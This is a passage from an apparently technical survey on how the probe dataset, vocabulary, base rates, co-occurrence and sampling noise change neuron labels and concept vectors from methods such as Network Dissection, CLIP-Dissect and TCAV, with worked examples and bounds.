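Unit 184's labels probably differ because Pascal lacks "cradle" and ADE20k lacks "cat". "Cradle" scores 0.0 on Pascal for all four units that have this label with ADE20k, and "cat" scores 0.0 on ADE20k for both units that have it with Pascal. However, a zero doesn't prove that a concept is absent, because the scores are rounded to three decimals. "Bird" scores 0.0 on ADE20k for one unit but 0.002 for another, so ADE20k must contain some birds.

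The labels for unit 239 look more like a real disagreement. Both datasets contain horses and pool tables, since "horse" scores above zero on ADE20k for this unit and "pool table" scores 0.006 on Pascal for unit 446. But if horses are as rare in ADE20k as their scores suggest, the unit could detect horses very well and still get another label on that dataset.

Unit 185 shows the clearest disagreement. Both datasets use the label "chair", and chairs are about equally common in each. Yet the unit's score for "chair" falls from 0.077 on ADE20k to 0.011 on Pascal, where "horse" scores 0.153. The relative threshold could explain this drop. If the unit responds to chairs but even more strongly to horses, Pascal's horses will take up most of the top 0.5% of activations, and most chairs will fall below the cut-off. The unit would then be polysemantic but still fail the check, because its response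 to chairs exceeds the cut-off only when horses are rare.

Only 7 of 69 units passed, but this is weak evidence against polysemantic units, because a unit passes only if both concepts have usable names in one dataset, are common enough there, and activate the unit about equally strongly. The table doesn't show that the remaining units are polysemantic either. Unit 185 might respond to a shape that chairs and horses share, such as thin legs, in which case both labels would be wrong. Checking this would require looking at the images, or comparing the unit's raw activations on chairs and horses using a single threshold for both datasets. As with the concept vectors, there is no control within one dataset.

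### The same images with different labels

Swapping ADE20k for Pascal changes both the images and the annotations. La Rosa and Gilpin changed only the annotations, keeping the ADE20k images and the list of concepts but replacing the human-drawn outlines with outlines from a segmentation model. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest, and described each range by a formula of up to three concepts.

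In the two lowest ranges, the explanations from human and machine outlines shared 86% and 91% of their concepts. In the highest range, the closest to what Network Dissection analyzes, they shared only 56%, even though the network, images and vocabulary were the same. We can't compare these percentages directly with the 60 or 69 units out of 123, because a formula of three concepts can differ in more ways than a single word. But the drop to 56% suggests that annotation could account for a good part of the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal.

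Some of these changes are harmless, as when a unit's label is "cdplayer" with human outlines and "videoplayer" with machine outlines. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute mismatches in 12% of all concepts to differences in granularity, as between "mountain" and "hill". For another 17%, the two concepts appear together in more than half of the images that activate the explanation. For the remaining 19%, they seldom or never appear together, and La Rosa and Gilpin attribute many of these mismatches to gaps in the vocabulary. When no available word fits what a unit responds to, small differences in the outlines can determine which unsuitable label it gets. One unit, for example, seemed to respond to shop windows, which ADE20k doesn't label. Its formula was a string of synonyms for "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the formula included them and the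 score rose.

Another experiment used a probe dataset that plainly doesn't suit the model: ADE20k, with its human labels, for a ResNet50 trained to identify bird species in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The best-matching concepts in the highest activation range included "car", with an IoU of 0.22, and "pool table" again, with 0.328. The "pool table" score is higher than any in the list of 123 units, so a high IoU doesn't guarantee that a label is related to the model's task.

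La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 people to rate explanations of the bird model from 1 to 5. One set of explanations used ADE20k as the probe dataset, and the other used bird photographs with machine-generated outlines. The two sets received similar ratings for how well the concepts matched the active regions (3.17 for ADE20k and 3.32 for the bird photographs). However, people rated the ADE20k explanations much less relevant to the task of telling birds apart (1.51, compared with 4.30 for the bird photographs).

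A formula can also contain "NOT" before a concept. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such concepts suppress the unit in networks trained on ImageNet. They pasted a small patch into a corner of the 100 images that activated each unit most and measured the change in activation. In VGG19, an older image network, the average activation was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with patches that showed the concept after "NOT". The concept therefore had almost no effect on the unit, and the "NOT" mainly recorded where the concept and the unit's activity did not overlap in the probe images.

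However, Hesse and colleagues did find other patches that suppress units. The image patches that activated each unit least reduced the average in VGG19 from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches reduced it only to 2.68. Labels based on the highest activations leave out this suppression, which could also contribute to the differences between datasets. For example, a unit that responds to beds but is suppressed by people would match "bed" well in ADE20k's empty bedrooms and poorly in Pascal's, where there is usually someone on the bed.

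### Labels from a model that matches images with words

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP to separate the choice of images from the choice of vocabulary, which Network Dissection can't do. The user supplies any collection of images, without labels, and any list of words. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, and the method separately records how strongly each image activates the unit. It then looks for the word that best fits the images with the highest activations. In its simplest form, the score of word $t$ for unit $k$ is

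$$\text{sim}(t, k) = \log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t) ,$$

where $B_k$ is the set of images that activate the unit most. The first term is high if CLIP finds the word likely for all of these images. The second term lowers the score of words that would fit the top images of many units, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The default version works in the same way but gives the top 100 images gradually decreasing weights.

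Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the final layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Each unit in that layer stands for one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the correct label is known. They kept the model fixed and varied the probe images, and did this for two vocabularies, the 1,000 class names and 20,000 common English words. With the common words, they measured how close the chosen word was in meaning to the class name, using the cosine similarity of their language model embeddings.

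| Probe images | Correct class name chosen | Similarity with 20,000 common words |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% | 0.37 |
| Broden | 70.5% | 0.39 |
| ImageNet validation | 95.0% | 0.53 |
| ImageNet validation and Broden | 95.4% | 0.52 |

CIFAR-100 contains tiny images of 100 kinds of things. Its training set has 50,000 images, as many as the ImageNet validation set, so the number of images can't explain the gap in label quality. The images closest to the model's training data gave the best labels, which supports Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice on choosing a probe dataset.

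The accuracies in the table imply a minimum for how many labels changed. With the ImageNet images, 95.0% of the units got the right name, and with CIFAR-100 only 46.2% did, so at least 48.8% of the units must have received different labels. Between ImageNet and Broden, the minimum is 24.5%. The model, vocabulary and method stayed the same, so this is the cleanest evidence that the images alone can change a large share of neuron labels.

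The vocabulary also affects the labels. With the ImageNet images fixed, the similarity to the class name was 0.42 with Broden's concepts or 3,000 common words, 0.47 with 10,000 words and 0.53 with 20,000. It rose to 0.97 when the vocabulary was the list of class names. That is a best case, because nobody has a list of correct answers for the hidden units people want to understand.

CLIP's scores, unlike IoU, don't drop to zero when the images lack a concept. Although CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect used it to find the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units (39%) and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units (37%), not far below the 46.2% for all units. It identified a heron unit from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because both the ResNet50 and CLIP represent these as slightly more like a heron than other pictures. A zero in the cross-check of the 69 units,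 by contrast, may just mean that the concept or its name was missing.

Oikarinen and Weng also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on the final layer of a Places365 ResNet18, using Broden for both. For the 267 classes whose names are among Broden's labels, Network Dissection gave the correct name 43.8% of the time and CLIP-Dissect 58.1%. Final-layer units represent whole scenes, which suit Network Dissection poorly because it compares regions of an image. Still, since labels from a single dataset are so often wrong, some disagreements between two datasets will be between two wrong labels.

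CLIP-Dissect is still in use. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies the original code, with minor changes, to vision transformers, a newer type of image network. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) generates candidate labels from the photographs in MS COCO and assigns them to units using ImageNet, so the choice of either dataset could affect the result.

These methods also depend on the dataset used to train CLIP. Oikarinen and Weng note that their method works well only for images and concepts that CLIP handles well, and may fail for specialised subjects such as astronomy. For its case study on skin lesions, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* uses a version of CLIP made for that field.

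### Generated images in place of a probe dataset

Some recent methods generate their own probe images. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest a concept for a unit and an image generator to make five pictures of it. The concept's score is the unit's average activation on these pictures. The language model suggests another concept based on the scores so far, usually ten times in all, and then proposes one that summarises the best three. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

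The search begins with ten ImageNet class names, five that score highly for the unit and five chosen at random. For one unit, the early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search ended at "weightlifting". On average, the language model suggested the final label for 25% of the units, and that label scored higher than all ten initial class names.

The starting list can still misdirect the search. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that the method missed a feature related to graduation clothes, which they attribute partly to starting from class names unrelated to that feature.

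The image generator now takes the place of the probe dataset, and Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the effect of replacing their usual generator, SDXL, with the newer FLUX. The labels found with FLUX scored lower on a benchmark that uses SDXL images, though still higher than those from CLIP-Dissect and two other methods. On a test with natural images, the two generators did about equally well, so the SDXL benchmark apparently favours labels found with its own generator. These are average scores, however, and two generators could reach the same average with different labels for many units.

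The labels also look much better on one test than on the other. On the benchmark, images generated from a label activate the unit more than control images do, with an average AUC of 0.95. On natural images, the average correlation between a unit's activation and how well its label fits each image is only about 0.05. A single label can describe what strongly activates a unit while accounting for less than 1% of the variation in its activity across a dataset.

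## The mathematics of why one model yields different explanations

Some of the disagreement between probe datasets follows from how the methods define an explanation, and would remain even with perfect labels and unlimited images. In that ideal case, the general formula for the label of a unit $f$ becomes

$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c \in C}\; \text{sim}_P(f, c) ,$$

where $C$ is still the vocabulary, and $P$, the distribution from which the probe images come, replaces the probe dataset. The score $\text{sim}_P$ depends on averages over $P$. If the unit either fires or doesn't fire on each image, three numbers are enough to calculate a score such as IoU: the base rate $p$ of the concept, the share $q$ of all images on which the unit fires, and the response rate $r$, which is the share of images with the concept on which it fires. The network's weights fix whether the unit fires on a given image,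 but all three numbers can change with the images.

A change of probe dataset can alter the result in four ways:

- Vocabulary: if the best word is missing from $C$, the unit gets the next best one.
- Base rates: a concept can become more or less common while the unit responds to it exactly as before.
- Co-occurrence: different things can accompany the concept, including things that nobody has labelled. The concept's usual position in the picture belongs here too.
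- Sampling error: a finite set of images gives only an estimate of $\text{sim}_P$, and the concept with the highest estimate may not have the highest true score.

Using more images from the same source reduces only the sampling error. Differences in image distribution, concept vocabulary or annotation change the quantity that the method estimates. Yan and colleagues assume in their theory that the probe images are independent draws from one underlying distribution, so their guarantees cover sampling error but not a move from ADE20k to Pascal. Differences in annotation act much like a change of vocabulary, since "sofa" then refers to a slightly different set of pixels.

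For neuron labels, the vocabulary is the easiest of the four to control. Each concept's score depends only on that concept and the neuron, so adding or removing concepts never reorders the rest. A researcher can keep only the concepts that both datasets label and compare the top-scoring concept from each. This doesn't work as well for concept regression, which fits all the weights together, so removing one concept changes the weights of the others.

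### A label that flips with the base rates

Suppose a unit fires on 200 of the 10,000 images in each of two datasets. In both, it fires on 60% of the images with pool tables and 60% of those with horses, and no image has both. Dataset A has 100 images with pool tables and 10 with horses, while dataset B has 10 with pool tables and 100 with horses.

| | Images with the concept | Unit fires on | IoU |
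|---|---|---|---|
| Pool table, dataset A | 100 | 60 | 60/240 = 0.25 |
| Horse, dataset A | 10 | 6 | 6/204 = 0.029 |
| Pool table, dataset B | 10 | 6 | 6/204 = 0.029 |
| Horse, dataset B | 100 | 60 | 60/240 = 0.25 |

The unit gets the label "pool table" with dataset A and "horse" with dataset B, although it responds to each concept in the same way in both. In terms of the three numbers,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{rp}{q + p - rp} ,$$

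which always rises with $p$ when $r$ and $q$ stay the same.

Even a much stronger response may not make up for a low base rate. If the unit fired on all ten horses in dataset A, the IoU for "horse" would be 10/200, or 0.05, and the label would still be "pool table". Dataset A would need more than 50 horses for this perfect response to beat a 60% response to pool tables. The tenfold difference in the example is modest compared with real datasets, since Ramaswamy and colleagues found dogs 24 times as common in Pascal as in ADE20k. Base rates could therefore explain unit 239's two labels, "pool table" and "horse".

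### Scores that ignore base rates

The obvious alternative is to score each concept by its response rate $r$. This rate is 0.6 for both concepts in both datasets, so changing the dataset does not change their ranking. The concepts tie, which is arguably the right result for this unit.

The response rate has two conflicting names. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) call it "precision" because they treat the concept as a prediction of when the unit fires. Yan and colleagues, the same three people, call it "recall" because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept. The reverse quantity, called the "concept share" here, is the share of the unit's firings that contain the concept, and its two names are swapped. It equals $rp/q$, so it does depend on the base rate.

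Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate a serious weakness of both scores with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet".

| Label | Response rate | Concept share | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The response rate can't distinguish "pet" from the overly specific "dog" and "cat", because the unit fires on every dog and every cat, and the concept share can't distinguish it from the overly general "animal". IoU correctly gives the label "pet". The table also shows that the label depends on the vocabulary, since without the word "pet" the IoU label would be "dog".

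Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two failures into tests. The missing-labels test starts with the correct concept for a unit and deletes each of its positive labels with probability one half. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random images until the concept has about twice as many. Both changes make the concept a worse description of the unit, so a good score should fall. They counted the share of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001 of its full range. They averaged the results over eight settings with vision and language models, and also simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for over 90% of units in every test.

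The table below gives results on real units for ten of the 18 scores. AUC means the same as for CAVs, except that it compares how strongly the images activate the unit. F1 always ranks concepts in the same order as IoU, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Score | Fell with missing labels (% of units) | Fell with extra labels (% of units) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 45.7 | 99.8 | no |
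| Concept share | 98.7 | 0.0 | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | no |
| AUC | 52.8 | 100.0 | no |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8 | 99.3 | no |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | yes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | yes |

The response rate fell for 45.7% of units in the missing-labels test, close to the 50% expected by chance. A random half of the pet pictures has the same response rate as the full set, apart from chance variation, and only the base rate differs. A score that ignores base rates therefore can't pass this test.

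The five scores that passed would all flip the label with dataset B. In dataset A, correlation and cosine similarity are both 0.42 for "pool table" and 0.13 for "horse", while F1 is 0.40 and 0.06, and AUPRC is 0.19 and 0.04. Giving extra weight to images of rare concepts, so that every concept had the same base rate, would prevent the flip. But IoU would then rank concepts by response rate alone, which was the original problem.

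AUC also ignores base rates. In the simulations, it detected the missing labels when the concept was in at least 1% of the images, but not when it was in 0.1% or less. When a concept is rare, too few images lose their label to affect the average over all the unlabeled images.

Ignoring base rates may matter less in practice than these tests suggest. Oikarinen and colleagues also scored many pairs of units and concepts, mostly with units from a network's final layer, for which they knew the correct matches. They measured how consistently each score ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones, on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets about 0. Correlation did best with 0.88. IoU (0.81) and the response rate (0.80) were nearly equal, while the concept share got only 0.67. A unit can get an overly specific label only if the list of concepts contains one, and these lists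 may have included few pairs like "dog" and "pet".

### Directions that separate equally well

CAVs can differ between datasets even when the concept has the same base rate in both. Take a layer with only two activations, and suppose that the images with sofas and those without form two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds. Both clouds have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each activation varies and how the two vary together. If $\delta$ is the difference between the averages of the two clouds, the direction that separates them best is

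$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

Let sofas raise the first activation by 1 and leave the second unchanged, so that $\delta = (1, 0)$. Each activation has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. The best direction is then proportional to $(1, -\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.9$ in one dataset and $\rho = -0.9$ in the other, the directions are $(1, -0.9)$ and $(1, 0.9)$, and their cosine similarity is

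$$\frac{1 - 0.81}{1 + 0.81} \approx 0.10 .$$

Both directions separate the images in their own dataset with an AUC of about 0.95.

The second activation doesn't respond to sofas, but it helps detect them because it is correlated with the noise in the first. When the two rise and fall together, subtracting most of the second from the first cancels much of the variation unrelated to sofas. When they move in opposite directions, adding it has the same effect. The first activation alone would give an AUC of only 0.76.

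One fixed network can produce both correlations. Suppose that windows raise both activations, while people raise the first and lower the second. The correlation is then positive in a dataset where mainly the presence of windows varies from image to image, and negative in one where mainly the presence of people varies. This can happen even if windows and people are no more common in images with sofas than in images without them.

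In this example, each direction works poorly on the other dataset, with an AUC of about 0.65. This would not show up in the AUCs that Ramaswamy and colleagues report, because each is measured on the vector's own dataset. Their average cosine of 0.087 is close to the 0.10 calculated here, but the similarity means little because the result depends on the chosen correlations of ±0.9. With correlations of ±0.5, the cosine would be 0.60. The example proves only that two vectors can both have a high AUC and still be almost at right angles.

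*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) calls such irrelevant signals "distractor directions" and proposes avoiding them by using the difference between the averages, $\delta$, as the CAV. It reports that these "pattern-based" CAVs are closer to the true concept direction than those from linear classifiers. In the sofa example, they would be $(1, 0)$ in both datasets, but with the lower AUC of 0.76.

The difference of averages can still change with the dataset if something else tends to accompany the concept. Suppose that a window shifts the activations by $(1, 1)$ and that, in one dataset, windows are 40 percentage points more common in images with sofas than in images without them. The difference of averages becomes $(1.4, 0.4)$. If the other dataset instead has people 40 points more often in images with sofas, and a person shifts the activations by $(1, -1)$, the difference there becomes $(1.4,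 -0.4)$. The cosine between the two differences is 0.85.

The choice between the two kinds of CAV may also matter less when there are few images. In *Probing the Probes*, the pattern-based and classifier-based vectors were very similar on average. The classifiers had only 100 training images per concept, far fewer than the number of activations, which is probably too few to learn how the activations vary together. A linear classifier separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. With so many activations, many other directions would have fitted equally well, and the one it found depended partly on the optimisation algorithm.

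### Regression weights that change sign

Co-occurrence also affects class explanations from concept regression. Suppose that a model adds 3 points to its "bedroom" score whenever it detects a nightstand and ignores lamps completely. The annotators have labelled lamps but not nightstands. An ordinary least-squares regression of the score on "lamp" then gives the weight

$$3 \times \big[P(\text{nightstand} \mid \text{lamp}) - P(\text{nightstand} \mid \text{no lamp})\big] .$$

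In a dataset of images showing whole bedrooms, nightstands might be in 60% of the images with a lamp and 10% of those without, which gives lamps a weight of +1.5. In a dataset where most lamps stand on office desks, the shares might be 10% and 20%, and the weight would be −0.3. Lamps would appear as evidence for a bedroom in the first explanation and against it in the second, although the model doesn't use lamps.

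If the annotators had also labelled nightstands, the regression would give "lamp" a weight of zero in both datasets. Missing vocabulary and co-occurrence together produce the weight on "lamp", so a longer list of concepts would help.

Even with a full vocabulary, the weights can depend on the dataset if the model combines concepts in a way that a weighted sum can't express. Suppose that the score rises by 1 only when the image contains both a bed and a lamp, and that the two occur independently. The best weight for "bed" then equals the fraction of images that contain lamps, so it would be 0.30 in a dataset with lamps in 30% of the images and 0.05 in one with lamps in 5%. These exact formulas don't hold for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, but its weights also depend on which concepts occur together.

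### Experiments that change one property at a time

Some experiments described earlier each isolate one of the four sources. Piratla and colleagues varied only the number of images of each colour in their toy example, and the tests of CLIP-Dissect varied only the vocabulary. Co-occurrence is harder to isolate because changing what accompanies a concept usually means using different photographs.

*Probing the Probes* tests concept classifiers trained without any real examples of the concept. The researchers first trained an ordinary linear classifier for a concept such as "horse" on the activations of a fixed ResNet50. They ran it on more images without horses until they had 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. Then they trained a second classifier with these 50 mistakes as its "horse" examples. When tested on real examples of 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way had an average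 accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The average cosine between the two classifiers' vectors for the same concept was 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts from the same kind of room, had a cosine of 0.44.

The researchers conclude that ordinary CAVs rely heavily on spurious correlations, such as the grass around a horse. However, the experiment's design produces some of the similarity between the two classifiers' directions. The first classifier selects the images that train the second, so the second will tend to learn the same direction whatever caused the mistakes. Some mistakes may also be images of cows, which share features with horses rather than a background, or of horses that the annotators missed.

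Images generated to match each CAV as closely as possible give more direct evidence of co-occurrence. The images for "car" contained roads and vegetation. When the researchers trained the vectors to match object outlines instead of whole-image labels, the generated images had less road around the cars, less water around the boats and less grass around the horses. For "building", the vectors trained on whole-image labels often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky. A dataset of buildings photographed indoors would presumably give a different vector.

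In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) varied where a concept appeared in the probe images. They built Elements, a synthetic dataset of images containing several small shapes, each with a chosen colour, texture and position. They trained a model on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". Keeping the model and method fixed, they then fitted CAVs for "striped" using probe images with stripes anywhere, only on the left or only on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the TCAV scores were high when the probe images had stripes on the left. When the stripes were on the right, the scores often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors.

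Both results are correct for this model, since it had to learn that stripes count only on the left. But a user with only the second set of images might conclude that stripes don't matter to this class at all. Here the dependence on the probe dataset shows that the position of the stripes matters to the model, if the user knows how the two sets differ.

The same study varied the contrast images for a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, while keeping the positive images of each clinical concept the same. The vectors classified test images with 50–65% accuracy when the contrast images were random, and with 60–75% accuracy when experts had labelled the contrast images as lacking the concept.

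Oddly, though, the better vector for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures", with a cosine of 0.11, and had a zero or negative cosine with every other concept. The pattern disappeared with random contrast images. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that it arises because the two concepts share contrast images, and they take it as a sign that the vectors don't represent their concepts. A milder reading is that both vectors point from "no vascular structures" to "some vascular structures", so they partly represent the presence of such structures, whether regular or irregular.

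Although the vectors changed, the TCAV scores for the two kinds of contrast images were not qualitatively different. *Probing the Probes* reports a similar result for a "dog" vector fitted by several methods, with TCAV scores calculated for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The scores from the different methods were strongly correlated, and with every method a step along the vector raised the prediction of dog breeds about 70% of the time. But Nicolson and colleagues trust neither set of melanoma scores, because one comes from vectors with low accuracy and the other from vectors with doubtful meaning.

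Nicolson and colleagues studied possible confounders in the skin images, such as dark borders and rulers. They compared the original probe images with randomly flipped copies, which removed any bias towards one side. With the flipped copies, accuracy improved and the TCAV scores became significant in more layers. It remained unclear whether the network uses rulers as evidence of cancer, because the ruler score was above that of random vectors in one layer and below it in another.

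Nicolson and colleagues also directly varied how often two concepts occurred together, but not with a fixed model. They made three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour and shape was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, red and triangles always occurred together. The cosine similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" rose with each version, and in the third was almost as high as between two vectors for the same concept. In the second version, "red" also got high TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape.

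They consider these scores misleading because the model classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly and so probably doesn't use colour. But a model could classify them all correctly and still treat red as extra evidence for a triangle, which would be sensible when nothing else is red. They also trained a new model on each version, so the rising cosine could come from the model as well as from the probe images. To separate the two, one could keep the model from the first version and vary only how often red and triangles occur together in the probe images.

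## How much of the difference is sampling noise

If someone collected ADE20k again from the same sources and by the same rules, the photographs would be different and some explanations would change by chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not measure this sampling noise when they swapped ADE20k for Pascal. Other studies have since estimated it for neuron labels and concept vectors, and one has tried to remove it from class explanations.

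### A bound on the error of a neuron label

Yan and colleagues use mathematics from learning theory, which studies how well a model trained on a sample will do on new data. Training means searching many possible networks for one whose outputs match human labels. Labelling a neuron is roughly the reverse, because the neuron stays fixed and the search runs through a list of concepts. Both searches pick the candidate with the best score on a limited sample, and that score tends to be a little too high because it is partly due to luck.

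Suppose that one concept's score on the probe dataset differs from its true score by more than $r(\delta)$ with a probability of at most $\delta$. The true score is what the concept would get with unlimited images from the same source. A vocabulary of $|C|$ concepts gives luck more opportunities, so Yan and colleagues divide $\delta$ among them. They prove that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

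$$\max_{c \in C}\; \big|\widehat{\text{sim}}(f,c) - \text{sim}(f,c)\big| \;\le\; r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right).$$

In the worst case, sampling error raises the chosen concept's score by $r(\delta/|C|)$ and lowers the best concept's score by the same amount. The chosen concept's true score is therefore at most $2r(\delta/|C|)$ below the best concept's. Sampling error can still change the ranking of two concepts with nearly equal true scores, so the bound limits how much worse the chosen concept fits but does not determine which concept is chosen.

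The size of $r$ depends on the score:

| Score | $r(\delta)$ | What counts as the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)\,/\,2n}$ | all $n$ images |
| AUC | $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)\,/\,2p(1-p)n}$ | all images, reduced by the base rate $p$ |
| IoU | $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)\,/\,2m}$ | the $m$ images in the union |

Accuracy here is the share of images in which the unit is active and the concept present, or the unit inactive and the concept absent. Yan and colleagues define the quantities that make up $m$ as fractions of the dataset in their table, but use counts in their derivation. The quantities must be counts, because with fractions the error would not shrink as the dataset grew.

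For Pascal's 10,103 images, a vocabulary of 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, $\delta/|C|$ is 0.00005 and the logarithm is about 10.6. The error in accuracy is then at most $\sqrt{10.6/20{,}206}$, or 0.023. The error in IoU with 500 images in the union is at most $\sqrt{10.6/1{,}000}$, or about 0.10, so the chosen label could have a true IoU as much as 0.21 below that of the best label. A union of this size is realistic, because a unit that fires on 5% of Pascal's images fires on 505 of them. Reducing the IoU error to 0.02, half of Network Dissection's usual threshold, would require a union of over 13,000 images, more than Pascal contains.

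These numbers don't carry over directly to Network Dissection, which counts pixels. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so a photograph of one bed provides little more evidence than a single observation. The effective sample size is probably much closer to the number of images than to the number of pixels, so setting $m$ to the number of pixels would probably greatly understate the error. Network Dissection also calculates each unit's threshold from the same images, whereas the theorem assumes the threshold is fixed in advance.

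The bound is also pessimistic because it has to hold for all 1,000 concepts at once and for any true IoU. For a single concept with an IoU of 0.1 and 500 images in the union, the standard error is only $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/500}$, or 0.013. The bound therefore allows for a lot of noise but isn't evidence that there is any.

Increasing the vocabulary from 1,000 to 20,000 words raises the error for accuracy only from 0.023 to 0.026. The longer list may still cause more trouble in practice, because it contains more near-synonyms whose true scores differ by less than this error.

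Sampling noise can be much larger for rare concepts. "Dog" has a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k. The bound on the sampling noise in its AUC is 0.07 in Pascal and 0.23 in ADE20k, even though ADE20k has almost twice as many images.

Yan and colleagues simulated sampling noise for a unit that fires on 5% of images. They drew 1,000 random datasets and recorded the 95th-percentile error of each measure. For a concept in 5% of images, accuracy had the smallest error, followed by AUC, then by IoU, the response rate and the concept share, which were about equal. For a concept in 0.1% of images, AUC and the response rate had much larger errors than IoU and the concept share. Only about ten of 10,000 images contain such a concept, and the response rate depends on those ten alone. IoU divides by the union, which still has about 500 images because it includes every image on which the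 unit fires.

A small standard error does not guarantee an informative estimate. The rare concept in this simulation has a true IoU of 0.018, and with 10,000 images the standard error is about 0.006, a third of that value. Its true accuracy is 0.951, but a concept that never occurs would get 0.950, so even a precise estimate of accuracy may not distinguish the two. This is consistent with the earlier finding that accuracy often does not fall when a concept loses half its labels.

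In a second simulation, the method had to choose among 1,000 concepts with base rates between 0.01% and 10%. The loss from choosing the wrong concept was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving the loss takes four times as many images. The labels of real units also change as the sample grows. Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet50 with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 ImageNet images, and one unit's labels were "merchandising", "slogan", "signage" and "signage".

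### Resampling one dataset

Yan and colleagues measure how much labels vary using the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling noise from a single sample. They draw images at random from the probe dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next, until they have a new dataset of the same size, in which some images appear several times and others not at all. They label the unit with this dataset, repeat the process 100 times, and count how often the unit gets each label. The network processes each image only once, so the 100 repeats added about 30% to CLIP-Dissect's running time.

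| Network | Share of resamples with the most frequent label: NetDissect | CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed to cover 90% of resamples: NetDissect | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

All the figures are averages over units. Yan and colleagues conclude from ResNet50 that Network Dissection is the more stable method, and suggest that it benefits from using the concept's location in the image. That can't be the whole explanation, because on ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, Network Dissection assigns a unit its most frequent label only 27.8% of the time. In their ResNet50 examples, CLIP-Dissect also assigned abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", so it may have been less stable because it had more words to choose from.

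These figures give a rough idea of how often labels would agree if a dataset swap changed only the sample. If a unit's most frequent label wins in a share $q$ of the resamples, two resamples give the same label with probability between $q^2$ and $q$. For Network Dissection on ResNet50, two resamples should therefore agree on about 63% to 79% of units. When ADE20k and Pascal were swapped, the two labels were identical or very similar for 54 of 123 units (44%), and identical for only 24.

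Sampling noise could explain a good part of the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal, but probably not all of it. The comparison is rough because the networks differ. The resampled dataset was apparently Broden, which contains both ADE20k and Pascal and should give steadier labels than either. But the 123 units had passed the IoU threshold with both datasets, which should make their labels steadier than average. For ConvNeXt-Base, two resamples would agree on at most 28% of the labels, so swapping probe datasets on that network would change most of the labels even if both datasets came from the same source.

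Bootstrap resampling can't show what a different dataset would give, so a label can look perfectly stable and still depend on the dataset. The invented unit described earlier is labeled "pool table" with dataset A and "horse" with dataset B. In dataset A it fires on 60 pool tables and 6 horses. These counts vary a little between resamples, but never enough for "horse" to win, so all 100 resamples would give "pool table". All 100 resamples of dataset B would give "horse".

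Yan and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the resamples. Starting with the most frequent label, they add labels to a set $S$ until it accounts for at least 95 of the 100 resamples. They want to know how likely it is that $S$ contains the "desired concept" $c^*$, which has a higher true score than every other concept by at least some margin $\Delta$. Let $p$ be the probability that one dataset gives the wrong label, $K$ the number of resamples and $k(S)$ the number whose label is in $S$. The theorem in the main text is

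$$P(c^* \in S) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=0}^{K-k(S)-1} \binom{K}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{K-i} .$$

The proof in the appendix ends with $p$ and $1-p$ swapped. This can't be intended, because the guarantee would then vanish as the labels became more reliable.

The main-text version is much weaker than the argument allows. With $K = 100$ and $k(S) = 95$, it gives the probability that at most four resamples are wrong, which is only 2.4% if $p$ is 0.1. But $S$ can miss the desired concept only if five or fewer resamples chose it, and when $p$ is 0.1, at least six are practically certain to choose it.

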